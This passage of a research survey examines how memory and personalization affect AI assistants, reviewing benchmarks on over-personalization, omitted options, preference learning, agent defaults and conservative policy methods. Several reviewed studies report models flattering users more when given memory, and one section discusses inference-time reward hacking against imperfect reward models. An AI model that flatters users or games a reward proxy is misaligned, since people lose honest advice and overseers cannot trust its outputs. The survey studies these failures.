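Memory lowered the overall scores by 26% to 61%. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini almost never made irrelevant personal references when the topic was unrelated to the user's interests, scoring 99.9 out of 100. Its score fell to 77.6 with a simple search of past conversations and to 38.0 with MemU, a system that also organizes and summarizes them. More elaborate systems generally did worse than simple search, even though some recalled facts better. With GPT-4o-mini, for example, MemOS answered 78% of factual questions about past conversations correctly, compared with 49% for simple search.

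Hu and colleagues found two reasons for these failures. The memory systems retrieved memories even when none were relevant, and the models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention as they gave the request, after adjusting for length. Filtering out irrelevant memories wouldn't be enough, because some questions only look related to the user's interests. For these, the misleading memories were often very similar to the question.

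Hu and colleagues designed OP-Bench's questions to expose over-personalization, so the benchmark doesn't measure the net value of memory. An assistant without memory can't bring up an irrelevant memory, so its near-perfect score on irrelevance is expected. The repetition measure can also penalize good answers, because a vegetarian who asks about restaurants, recipes and picnics should get vegetarian suggestions each time.

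### Useful options left out

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured what personalized advice omits. They tested 13 models with a user profile, with memories of past conversations, with both, and with neither. The profiles covered ten characteristics, including age, health, profession and preferences.

For 100 requests for advice, they collected every option the models suggested to any of 50 users, about 20 per request. A language model marked which options would be useful to each user, and human annotators agreed with 84% of a sample of its judgments. The main measure, useful-item recall, is the share of a user's useful options that the response includes.

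Average recall across the 13 models was 81% without personal information. It fell to 55% with memories, 43% with a profile and 40% with both. The models' omissions varied with users' gender, age and physical health, and Wang and colleagues found that some followed social stereotypes.

A shorter list isn't always worse. Someone who will try only one suggestion needs the best one, and useful-item recall doesn't measure whether that suggestion comes first or is explained well. The annotators' usefulness ratings did not closely follow the measured changes in behavior. The test also put memory at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues wrote memories that were related to the request but didn't help answer it.

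### Flattery

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations to study whether memory makes assistants more flattering. Over two weeks, 38 college students each asked a chatbot about 90 everyday questions. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A response counted as flattering if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

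The table shows how often the models flattered users without any context and how many percentage points each kind of context added.

| Model | No context | Added by conversation history | Added by memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 12 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 2 | 33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

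For three models, a short profile distilled from the conversations had a much larger effect on flattery than the conversations themselves. The profile came with an instruction to personalize, which may explain part of the difference. Adding unrelated, computer-generated conversations also made Llama 4 Scout more flattering by 15 points and Gemini by 9, so knowledge of the user can't explain all of the flattery. GPT 5.1's results show that memory doesn't have to increase flattery.

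Jain and colleagues also asked the students how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Conversation history raised these ratings by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the language model had inferred the student's politics correctly. If the aim is a balanced explanation, a more accurate model of the user can therefore make the response worse.

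There is some evidence that flattery does harm over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,400 American adults talked to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or used no AI. The title gives the main finding about the flattering version. The researchers assigned the flattery directly, so the experiment doesn't show how much flattery an assistant's memory would cause.

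### What users prefer

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closest to a direct comparison with the generic default. In it, 87 people compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. For each question, the same model wrote one response with the person's memories and one without. The researchers also varied the instructions for using memories. The rows for individual models show results under the middle instruction.

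| | Preferred no memory | Preferred memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully help | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.9% | 44.1% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 30.7% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.5% | 48.1% | 15.4% |

The small differences under the first two instructions could easily be due to chance. But telling the models to use memories whenever possible clearly made the responses less popular, and the choice of model mattered even more. With Gemini, people preferred the response without memory almost twice as often as the one with memory, while with GPT and Claude they more often preferred the one with memory.

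The researchers selected the 15 of each person's 100 questions where memory changed the response most. The results therefore don't show how memory affects a typical request, where it may make little difference. Judgments were also noisy. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they preferred the same response 68% of the time.

Language models were poor substitutes for these users as judges. Among comparisons where users had a strong preference, they chose the response with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and a reward model that had access to the memories chose it 81% of the time. A developer who relied on either model would conclude that memory was a clear improvement.

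In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated 54.6% of personalized responses as equal to or worse than generic ones. Personalized responses from the best models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were only slightly better than generic ones on average, and personalization made responses from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse. Every language-model judge gave higher ratings than people did.

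### Errors that only users noticed

The gap between automatic and human judgments also appeared in a study of deep research, where an AI tool searches the scientific literature and writes a long report. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers a researcher's interests from papers the researcher selects. It then suggests ways to tailor a report, such as adding a section on a certain method, and the researcher can accept, edit or reject each suggestion.

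In tests with simulated users, a language model given the user's profile chose the tool's personalized suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. But the personalized suggestions conflicted with the user's question more often. With Claude Sonnet 4, for example, 82% of personalized suggestions were consistent with the question, compared with 92% of generic ones.

Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 computer-science researchers for 90 minutes each as they used the tool. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what they rated, which included statements in their profiles, suggestions and parts of the reports. Their complaints revealed nine common errors that the automatic tests had missed:

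- Profiles misdescribed the user's field, treated something true of one paper as true of all the user's work, presented conventions of the field as personal traits, or drew false contrasts.
- Suggestions were too narrow or strayed from the question.
- Reports were too vague, used an unwanted format, or ignored part of an instruction.

The most common complaint, made about 44% of the rejected suggestions, was that they were too narrow. Balepur and colleagues told four language models exactly what each error was and gave them examples, but none predicted users' satisfaction better than always giving the most common answer.

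The interviews had no generic report for comparison. In an earlier pilot, five computer-science students compared personalized reports with generic ones, and all five preferred the personalized ones. But they had chosen how to tailor those reports, and they liked generic and personalized suggestions about equally, so control over the report may have mattered more than the profile.

### When a profile adds value

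*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,000 requests based on real conversations with a widely used Chinese assistant. Each model answered every request with and without a profile of the user's age group, region, education, stage of life, device type, AI use and feedback habits.

The judge was a reward model trained on cases where a user had asked the assistant to try again, with the second response assumed to be better. In a separate test, it correctly predicted which of two responses a user chose 77% of the time without the user's profile and 82% of the time with it. Human annotators were right 83% of the time.

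The judge preferred the unpersonalized response more often than the personalized one, even when it saw the user's true profile. It did so in 62.5% of comparisons without the profile and 54.8% with it. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this 7.7-point drop, so more than half of the drop came from a real match between the response and the user, and the rest came from showing the judge any profile at all.

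Profiles were most useful at the start of a conversation. The personalized response won 50.2% of comparisons when there had been no earlier messages, 42.7% after one exchange and 39.6% after four or more. Earlier messages can reveal much of what a profile would, so the profile adds less later on. That overlap doesn't explain why the profile makes responses worse, because an assistant that detected it could ignore the profile.

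Personalized responses won 63% of comparisons for users who often gave both positive and negative feedback and 61% for those who were mostly critical, but only about 39% for the two thirds of the sample who gave little or no feedback. By topic, they won most often in current affairs (51%) and least often in law (38%).

GPT-5.5 was the only model whose personalized responses won in all five groups of users defined by feedback habits, with win rates from 57% to 72%. It was also the only one that didn't systematically shorten its responses when it had a profile. The more a model shortened its responses, the worse it did, with a correlation of 0.96 across the seven models. Some of the harm may therefore have come from shorter answers rather than wrong guesses about what users wanted, though seven models are too few to be sure.

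None of the users in the sample compared the two responses themselves. The judge saw the users' feedback habits in the profile, so the differences between groups may partly reflect what the judge had learned about those groups. Hong and colleagues selected requests from conversations in which the user had disliked a response, so the results may not apply to requests that assistants usually handle well.

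Style may be the most promising thing to personalize. Hong and colleagues gave user profiles to 19 judges, including their own, and all of them got better at predicting which style a user would prefer, by 10.7 percentage points on average. The profiles did not, on average, help the judges recognize the user's current state or underlying need. Fradkin and colleagues analyzed votes on Arena and also found large differences in taste. They estimate that 46% of users dislike emoji. For a user with average tastes, a response with a table wins 54% of the time, but 42% of users prefer the response without one.

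### Weeks and months of use

In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) studied an AI diary companion's memory over four months. Forty people chatted with the companion and rated each conversation. The companion always had a summary of earlier conversations. In most conversations, the researchers also gave it randomly chosen amounts of the original text, either inserted directly or retrieved by search.

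More memory raised the companion's accuracy on test questions about past conversations from 20% to 70%. But users' satisfaction barely changed, differing by less than 0.06 standard deviations from the version that had only the summary. The study didn't include a version without memory, so it doesn't show whether the summary itself helped.

Users rarely referred to earlier conversations. The researchers found 72 cases where a user tested the companion's memory or mentioned something they had already told it or discussed with it. In one, a user planned to relax to music the companion had recommended, and the companion wished them a peaceful moment without naming any of the music. When the researchers asked the same model directly, it listed the musicians.

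When the model had access to all previous conversations, its responses showed memory of the topic in only 22% of these cases. Satisfaction ratings were 0.56 standard deviations higher in the conversations where they did. This difference is based on just 48 conversations, and the researchers did not randomly assign which responses used the memory, so something else may have caused it. When the companion brought up past conversations on its own, neither the accuracy nor the appropriateness of the reference was related to satisfaction.

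Akbulut and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 992 people talked with an assistant about relationships every day for five days. The assistant had summaries of their earlier conversations, a description of them based on a survey, or, in the control group, no personal information. Repeated use, not personalization, accounted for most of the change in how competent, useful and close the assistant seemed. Personalization did affect how much people disclosed and how open they were to advice, and the effects differed between the two personalized versions. The trial did not test whether personalized advice was better for people's relationships.

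Akbulut and colleagues also describe a 2025 trial by Kirk and others in which giving an assistant access to past chats had no detectable effect on how appealing people found it or on their social and emotional health. But this access did make people more likely to see the assistant as a friend than as a tool.

### Wrong information or poor use of it?

Some of the harm in these studies came from false or missing information. The deep-research tool overstated what researchers knew, and models in PrefDisco often answered before they had learned what mattered to the user. In social reasoning, asking more questions helped, which is what we would expect if the problem is too little data.

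But personalization often did harm even when the information about the user was correct. In PrefDisco, accuracy was 5.1 percentage points lower in the discovery condition than in the baseline. Two thirds of that loss also occurred in the oracle condition, which gave models the user's exact preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants could correct their own profiles, yet memory still made Gemini's responses less popular. The results also varied with the instructions, even though the memories came from the same profiles.

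Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can interpret a user's profile correctly but use it poorly. They took cases where a model's response had favored the user's preferences instead of staying neutral, and reversed the preference in the profile. In 94.8% of these cases, the response switched to the opposite side, even though the question called for a neutral assessment.

Much of this still counts as misspecification, because a preference model includes assumptions about when a preference matters. An assistant that brings up cooking when explaining HTTPS may be right that the user likes to cook, but it wrongly assumes that this affects what the user wants from every answer. Learning more about the user's favorite recipes would not correct that assumption. The model in the desk-and-phone example has the same problem, because it records the user's requests accurately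 but leaves out the situation.

In other failures, the preference model is correct but the assistant uses the information poorly. An assistant may identify that a user wants a solution without calculus but get the mathematics wrong. The diary companion could list the recommended musicians when asked, but did not mention them when the user brought up the music.

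## Whom does the generic default serve badly?

In the running example, the 4.6% of users whose ideals are more than 4 levels from the average account for 26% of the default's total loss. Real defaults can serve such users even worse, because the usual way of training assistants doesn't reliably produce the response that is best on average.

### How pooled preferences form a default

Developers often shape the default through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many people compare pairs of responses, and the developer fits one reward model to all their choices, as if a single noisily rational person had made them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this imaginary person a "mythical" user. The developer then trains the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly, while keeping the assistant close to the original model.

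*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies reward models trained on choices that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choices but that the model doesn't see, such as who made each comparison. It proves that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative.

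The Borda count depends on how many people prefer a response, but not on how much better it is for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 15% of applicants have low incomes, and they value an answer about the grant at 1 and an answer about something else at 0. The other 85% value the answer about the grant at 0 and the alternative at 0.1. The answer about the grant loses 85% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave out the grant. But the answer about the grant has an average value of 0.15, compared with 0.085 for the alternative.

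Better analysis of the same comparisons wouldn't solve the problem, because everyone would make the same choices even if low-income applicants valued the answer about the grant at only 0.5. Its average value would then be 0.075, and the chatbot would be right to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the response with the highest average value. They also prove that pooled training produces the right ranking if people's values vary around the average in the same way for every response, and independently from one response to another.

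However, pooled training doesn't always choose the majority's favorite. Suppose 60% of users like an answer with no caveats best, then one with a short caveat, then one with a long caveat. The other 40% like the short caveat best, then the long one, then none. The answer with no caveats beats each alternative 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 60%. The short caveat beats no caveat 40% of the time and the long caveat every time, so its count is 70% and it wins. The Borda count can thus pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among its known failures. Users can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the majority claimed to like the short caveat least, the short caveat's count would fall to 40% and the answer with no caveats would win.

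Hidden context also causes problems in real data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters judged how helpful responses were and others judged how harmless they were. A reward model trained on all the ratings scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to elicit one, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness ratings.

### How far the default can fall short

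Gölz and colleagues measure the loss from pooling by its distortion, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a training method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that people are noisily rational and that all values lie between 0 and 1. Let *b* measure how reliably people choose what they prefer (it equals 1/β in the earlier notation for noisy rationality). If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

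(*b*/2) × (1 + e^(−*b*)) / (1 − e^(−*b*)).

With *b* = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. The limit is then 2.53, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best average value.

Noisy choices reveal something about the strength of preferences, but very little when preferences are strong. In the Pell Grant example with *b* = 5, the answer about the grant wins 46% of comparisons if low-income applicants value it at 0.5 and 47% if they value it at 1. If 20% of applicants had low incomes and valued it at 1, the vote would be almost exactly tied, even though the answer about the grant would be worth 2.5 times as much on average. The proof uses a similar tie among many responses, so no method can reliably identify the one the minority needs.

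RLHF does worse than this limit. Even if the assistant can move any distance from the original model, the distortion grows at least in proportion to *b*. If the assistant has to stay close to the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with *b*, and has no upper limit for some ways of choosing the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats more than half the time. These are all worst-case results, so they don't measure how much value current defaults lose.

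### The case for learning individual preferences

In the June 2026 position paper, Gârbacea argues that models should learn individual preferences instead of aggregated ones. Preference data come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people, and a few thousand of them can shape responses for billions of users. The mismatch is worse for people in the minority in several ways. If 60% of users share the majority's taste on each of three unrelated traits, only 22% share it on all three.

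Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This would be true if the assistant knew what each user wanted, but a misspecified preference model can hurt people in the majority too. The paper considers six objections:

- **Current models are good enough.** Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never seen the alternative and that average satisfaction hides poorly served minorities. The point about minorities is convincing. But the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did see both versions, and they often preferred the one without memory.
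- **Personalization needs too much computing power and data.** Small add-ons to a shared model answer the concern about computing power, since one system can serve thousands of them on a single GPU. Gârbacea also argues that a few examples per user are enough, but Chen and colleagues could barely detect stable individual tastes in PRISM's short histories.
- **Society needs shared standards.** The reply is to personalize style and tone but keep accuracy and safety the same for everyone. This is sensible but hard to do, as the loss of accuracy in PrefDisco suggests.
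- **Detailed profiles make manipulation easier.** Gârbacea replies that making everyone use a system built for the majority is also manipulation, and cites evidence that prolonged use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That is a real cost of the default, but it doesn't make detailed profiles less dangerous. The paper acknowledges the danger and calls for users to be able to see, correct and delete what a system has learned.
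- **Preferences are unstable.** Gârbacea recommends more sophisticated models that separate lasting tastes from passing ones and behave cautiously when unsure. But a misspecified model can be sure and wrong.
- **Better general abilities should come first.** Gârbacea replies that the two goals don't compete, because a model that can't adapt to a user's expertise fails that user however well it scores on benchmarks.

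### When agents accept someone else's default

An agent that acts for a user can do harm by leaving a default in place. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng et al., 2026) tested seven agents on 130 tasks in a simulated iPhone. The requests left out details. Agents could infer some, such as the user's usual restaurant, from a log of 3,051 past activities, but had to ask about others, such as the number of guests. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in 47.7% of tasks.

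Ning and colleagues examined every failed run of two agents and found at least one error about the user's preferences in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's 79 failures and 84% of Qwen3.8-27B's 96. In one type of error, which they call "Silent Default", the agent never considers a detail it should have asked about and accepts the app's pre-filled value. For example, an agent told to book a round trip left the app's travel dates unchanged. In other cases, the agent guessed a detail it knew was missing, overlooked a preference that the log revealed, or drew the wrong conclusion from the log.

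Giving agents more information about the user did not make them better at judging when to ask questions. As Qwen received more of the log, the share of necessary questions it asked fell from 34% to 21%. Telling agents to clear up ambiguities before starting worked better, raising Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 39% to 54% and Qwen's from 26% to 35%, although both also asked more unnecessary questions.

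The benchmark doesn't show how often pre-filled values fail real users. It has only one fictional user. Where possible, Ning and colleagues also made the details that agents had to ask about differ from the pre-filled values, so that agents couldn't succeed by accepting them.

### Average gains can hide harm to a group

People whom the default serves badly may still do worse with personalization. Suppose an assistant gives answers at level 7 to everyone who uses technical terms. Level 7 is ideal for 80% of these users, but the other 20% use a screen reader and want level 4. Switching from the default of level 5 to level 7 lowers the average loss from 3.4 to 1.8 but raises the screen-reader users' loss from 1 to 9.

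Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, propose two tests for models that use group characteristics such as age and sex. Every group should do at least as well with its own predictions as it would, first, with a generic model trained without those characteristics and, second, with the predictions meant for any other group. The table shows how often two sleep apnea screening models misclassified patients in their training data.

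| Group | Patients | Generic model's error | Personalized model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Personalization reduced the overall error but increased it for young men and older women. The increases were only about one and three patients, respectively, but Suriyakumar and colleagues report the same pattern in test data. In four of six medical datasets, a standard personalized model failed at least one of the two tests for some group by a statistically significant margin.

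One cause is misspecification. In an invented example, 25 young men and 25 older women have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 older men do not. A generic model that predicts "healthy" for everyone makes 50 mistakes. The best personalized model that adds one adjustment for age and another for sex makes only 24. But all 24 mistakes are about young women, for whom the generic model made none. The personalized model can't represent how age and sex combine, so more data wouldn't help.

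Rare preferences cause similar problems in reward models. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary pooled reward model with several personalized ones on two datasets they had adapted to include users with rare preferences. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted which of two responses a user preferred.

| Users | Pooled | VPL | GPO | P-RLHF | PAFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
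| Personal-LLM, rare preferences | 57% | 50% | 34% | 70% | 75% |
| Personal-LLM, common preferences | 88% | 87% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| DSP, rare preferences | 31% | 31% | 34% | 70% | 74% |
| DSP, common preferences | 79% | 77% | 78% | 78% | 79% |

On DSP, the pooled model did worse than guessing for users with rare preferences, so a default trained on its scores would usually give them the response they liked less. P-RLHF, which learns a representation of each user, more than doubled the accuracy for these users. But on Personal-LLM, GPO made predictions slightly better for users with common preferences and much worse for users with rare ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that common preferences dominate the training of personalized models too. Their method, PAFO, trains specialized models for rare and common preferences, then combines them into one.

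Unusual users have the most to gain from accurate personalization, but their preferences are the hardest to learn from pooled data. Their results also barely affect average satisfaction. If 5% of users have a rare preference and their satisfaction falls by 10 percentage points, a gain of just over half a point for everyone else keeps the average from falling.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, found that pooled training can hide harm in the same way. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate comparisons. Two methods that learned one policy for everyone did better on average than serving a coffee at random, but worse for several groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. The paper's new method, which lets the choice depend on a person's groups, extends Nash learning's guarantee to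 every group named in advance, even if the groups overlap. For the worst-served group, the best single policy would have been 8% better than the new method, compared with 28% better than population-wide Nash learning.

Checking every group requires a lot of data. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, judge personalization by the smallest gain that any group receives. They prove that the size of the groups and the number of characteristics limit how reliably a standard test can detect such gains or harms. In some real datasets, no reliable test was possible. Ten yes-or-no characteristics, for example, define 1,024 possible groups, so 100,000 users would average about 98 per group. If 60% of a group were satisfied, an estimate from 98 users would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, enough to hide a considerable loss.

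A developer can't choose whom to personalize for just by finding the people the default serves worst. *HB-PVI* (2026) personalized an activity-recognition model for 47 participants. Personalizing helped some and harmed others, and the generic model's accuracy for a participant was almost unrelated to how much that participant gained (correlation −0.06). A model designed to predict who would be harmed was less accurate than assuming the average risk for everyone.

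## How can an assistant personalize and limit the damage?

Even if developers can't predict which users will be worse off with personalization, they can limit the harm from a wrong preference model. The assistant can stay close to the default, depart from it only when measured outcomes support the change, use each preference only where it is relevant, or check with the user before acting. These methods guard against different errors, so a product may need more than one.

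### Staying close to the default

A policy gives the probability of each response that an assistant might write. Let π₀ be the default policy, and let *r̂*(*y*) be the estimated reward of response *y* for a particular user. A common way to limit personalization is to use the policy

π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*r̂*(*y*)/λ).

An assistant can choose the policy with the highest estimated reward after subtracting a penalty of λ times the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the default. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) uses this kind of penalty, with a separate policy for each user and one default for everyone. The formula for this policy resembles a tempered posterior, with the default in place of the prior and 1/λ in place of the learning rate.

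If two responses are equally likely under the default and one has an estimated reward higher by λ, the assistant becomes about 2.7 times as likely to give that one as the other. A very large λ leaves the default nearly unchanged. As λ approaches zero, the assistant almost always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. An assistant can approximate the formula by writing several drafts with the default policy, then choosing among them with probabilities proportional to exp(*r̂*/λ).

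Suppose the default's answers have a mean level of 5 and a variance of 1. A user's ideal is 6, but the assistant estimates it at 9, so the estimated reward is minus the squared distance from 9.

| λ | Average level | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (default) | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| Near 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

As λ shrinks, the user first gains and then loses. Near level 5, more detail improves the answers both by the assistant's estimate and for the user. Once the average level is a little past 6, more detail still raises the estimate but no longer helps the user.

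*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for this turning point. At that point, the covariance between estimated and true reward is zero across the responses the assistant currently gives, so a higher estimated reward no longer goes with a higher true reward. To find that point, a developer needs true rewards for a sample of responses.

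One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the estimated reward wrong only for the highest-scoring responses. Even when the errors affected just the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than always picking the top-scoring draft, once there were about 50 drafts to choose from. In another experiment, some reward models' scores consistently conflicted with the true reward, and keeping the default was best in those cases.

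The possible harm depends on how far the policy moves. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the estimated reward over the default's responses. Let χ² be the average of (π(*y*)/π₀(*y*) − 1)² over those same responses, which is called the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

real gain ≥ estimated gain − ε√χ².

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) has a similar term in its bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, raising a response's probability from 50% to 75% puts at most 0.05 at risk. Raising it from 1% to 50% puts up to 0.49 at risk, because the reward model could be badly wrong about a rare response and still be accurate on average.

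Adjusting the default is riskiest for users with unusual tastes, whom it also serves worst. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on every method that uses only the default policy and an imperfect reward model. If the right response for a user makes up 1% of what the default would write and the reward model's error ε is 0.1, no such method can guarantee a shortfall below 0.25.

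The Kullback–Leibler penalty may also be too weak. Huang and colleagues penalize the chi-squared divergence instead, which makes a response's probability grow linearly with its estimated reward rather than exponentially. In their tests on math problems, picking the top-scoring draft improved accuracy at first but reduced it as the number of drafts grew, while accuracy with their method leveled off. Hsu and colleagues find that strong caution is most useful when many drafts have scores near the maximum. When high scores are rare, strong caution can prevent the assistant from finding a much better response, so their method adjusts the penalty for each prompt.

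Staying close to the default limits the harm from both estimation error and misspecification, but it can't make a wrong estimate useful. If the assistant estimated the ideal of the user in the table as 3 when it is really 9, every finite λ would do worse than the default. These penalties also measure differences in probability, not in consequences. An answer without a safety warning may be quite likely under the default policy, so the penalty would do little to stop an assistant from leaving the warning out.

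### Departing only when the data support it

A developer can also require evidence of improvement before replacing the default. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes one way to do this, known as safe policy improvement. The developer sets a minimum average reward, such as the default's, and an acceptable risk of error, such as 5%. The algorithm uses part of the data to find a promising policy and the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's average reward. If the bound is above the minimum, the algorithm returns the new policy. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the developer keeps the default. The chance of adopting a policy that falls below the minimum is then at most 5%, or roughly 5% if the bound is approximate.

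The data can come from the default itself if it sometimes gives the responses the new policy would give. The algorithm weights each observation by the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the default. This works when an assistant chooses among a few styles, but not when it writes entire texts, because two policies rarely write the same one. The developer would then need a randomized trial.

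Even a trial requires a lot of data. Suppose the default satisfies users in 60% of conversations and personalization satisfies them in 63%. The developer needs about 3,250 conversations with each version for personalization to have an 80% chance of passing the test. A large product can easily collect that many, but a single user can't. With 50 conversations of each kind, one user's results would pass only if personalization did better by about 16 percentage points.

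Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019) take a more selective approach in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. Their algorithm counts how often each action appears in the data for each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the default's probability for that action, and it optimizes only over the others. Suppose the threshold is 20, and an assistant has tried a concise style 40 times for a user's coding questions and 3 times for cooking questions. It could then change how often it uses that style for coding but not for cooking. With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the default, and a higher threshold reduces how much worse it could be.

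Some systems learn while they are in use. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among several options, one of which is the default. With high probability, its total reward must never fall below a set fraction of what the default would have earned, such as 95%. Suppose the default earns 0.6 per conversation on average and no response can earn less than 0. After 190 conversations with the default, the assistant can try 10 personalized ones. Even if all 10 earn nothing, it will still have 114, which is 95% of the 120 the default would have earned. If they go well, it can try more. The guarantee covers the running total, so individual conversations can still go badly.

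All three methods protect against estimation error because they require more evidence when data are scarce. How well they handle misspecification depends on what they assume. The test by Thomas and colleagues measures outcomes directly, so a bad policy proposed using a wrong preference model is unlikely to pass. The other two methods are more vulnerable. If the assistant doesn't record which device the desk-and-phone user is on, it treats two situations as one, with plenty of data, and confidently departs from the default. Conservative bandits that assume a formula for the reward have a similar problem, because their confidence intervals may exclude the true value if the formula is wrong.

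No amount of data helps if the measured reward is wrong. If users give higher ratings to flattery, a flattering policy will pass the test. The guarantees also assume that future conversations resemble past ones, and they cover averages, so a policy can pass while harming a minority of users. Repeated testing weakens the guarantees too. If a developer tests 20 useless versions separately, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

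### Using a preference only where it is relevant

An assistant can be right about a preference and still apply it to the wrong request. Feng and colleagues tested for this with RPEval, a benchmark that pairs requests with remembered preferences. In one example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. For each preference, the assistant has to choose whether to ignore it, add suggestions based on it to its general suggestions, or let it determine the whole response. The table shows how often people and models chose correctly when there was one preference to consider.

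| | Should ignore it | Should include it | Should let it decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |

The models did this badly even though they had instructions to judge whether each preference applied. With several preferences at once, people judged all of them correctly in 73% of cases, while no model did so in more than 6%. All these models are old, and newer ones may do better.

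Feng and colleagues also developed a method that uses the wording of a request to help judge whether a preference applies. For each way of using the preferences, it prompts the model to predict how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted that. Someone who wanted drumming at bedtime would probably have mentioned it, so a plain request for sleep music suggests that the preference for drumming doesn't apply. The method combines this with an estimate of what the user is likely to want given their preferences. Compared with the best simpler method, it raised the share of preferences that models handled correctly by 35% and reduced the severity of errors by 26%.

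The researchers then tested the method on past failures of a commercial assistant. The model handled all the preferences correctly in 73% of these cases with the method, compared with 48% without it. Simply reminding the model to consider relevance lowered the figure to 13%. Because the test used only cases where the assistant had failed, it doesn't show how often the method would spoil a good response.

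A simpler fix is to group memories under headings such as health, finance and schedule instead of giving the model one long list. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. They used 200 requests where memories from one part of life could wrongly influence an answer about another, and 100 requests where a memory was useful. The table shows average failure rates.

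| How the assistant receives memories | Irrelevant memories affect the answer | Useful memories go unused |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 56% | 23% |
| Eleven fixed headings | about 50% | 24% |
| Headings that a model can add to | about 47% | 21% |
| Only memories similar to the request | 24% | 71% |

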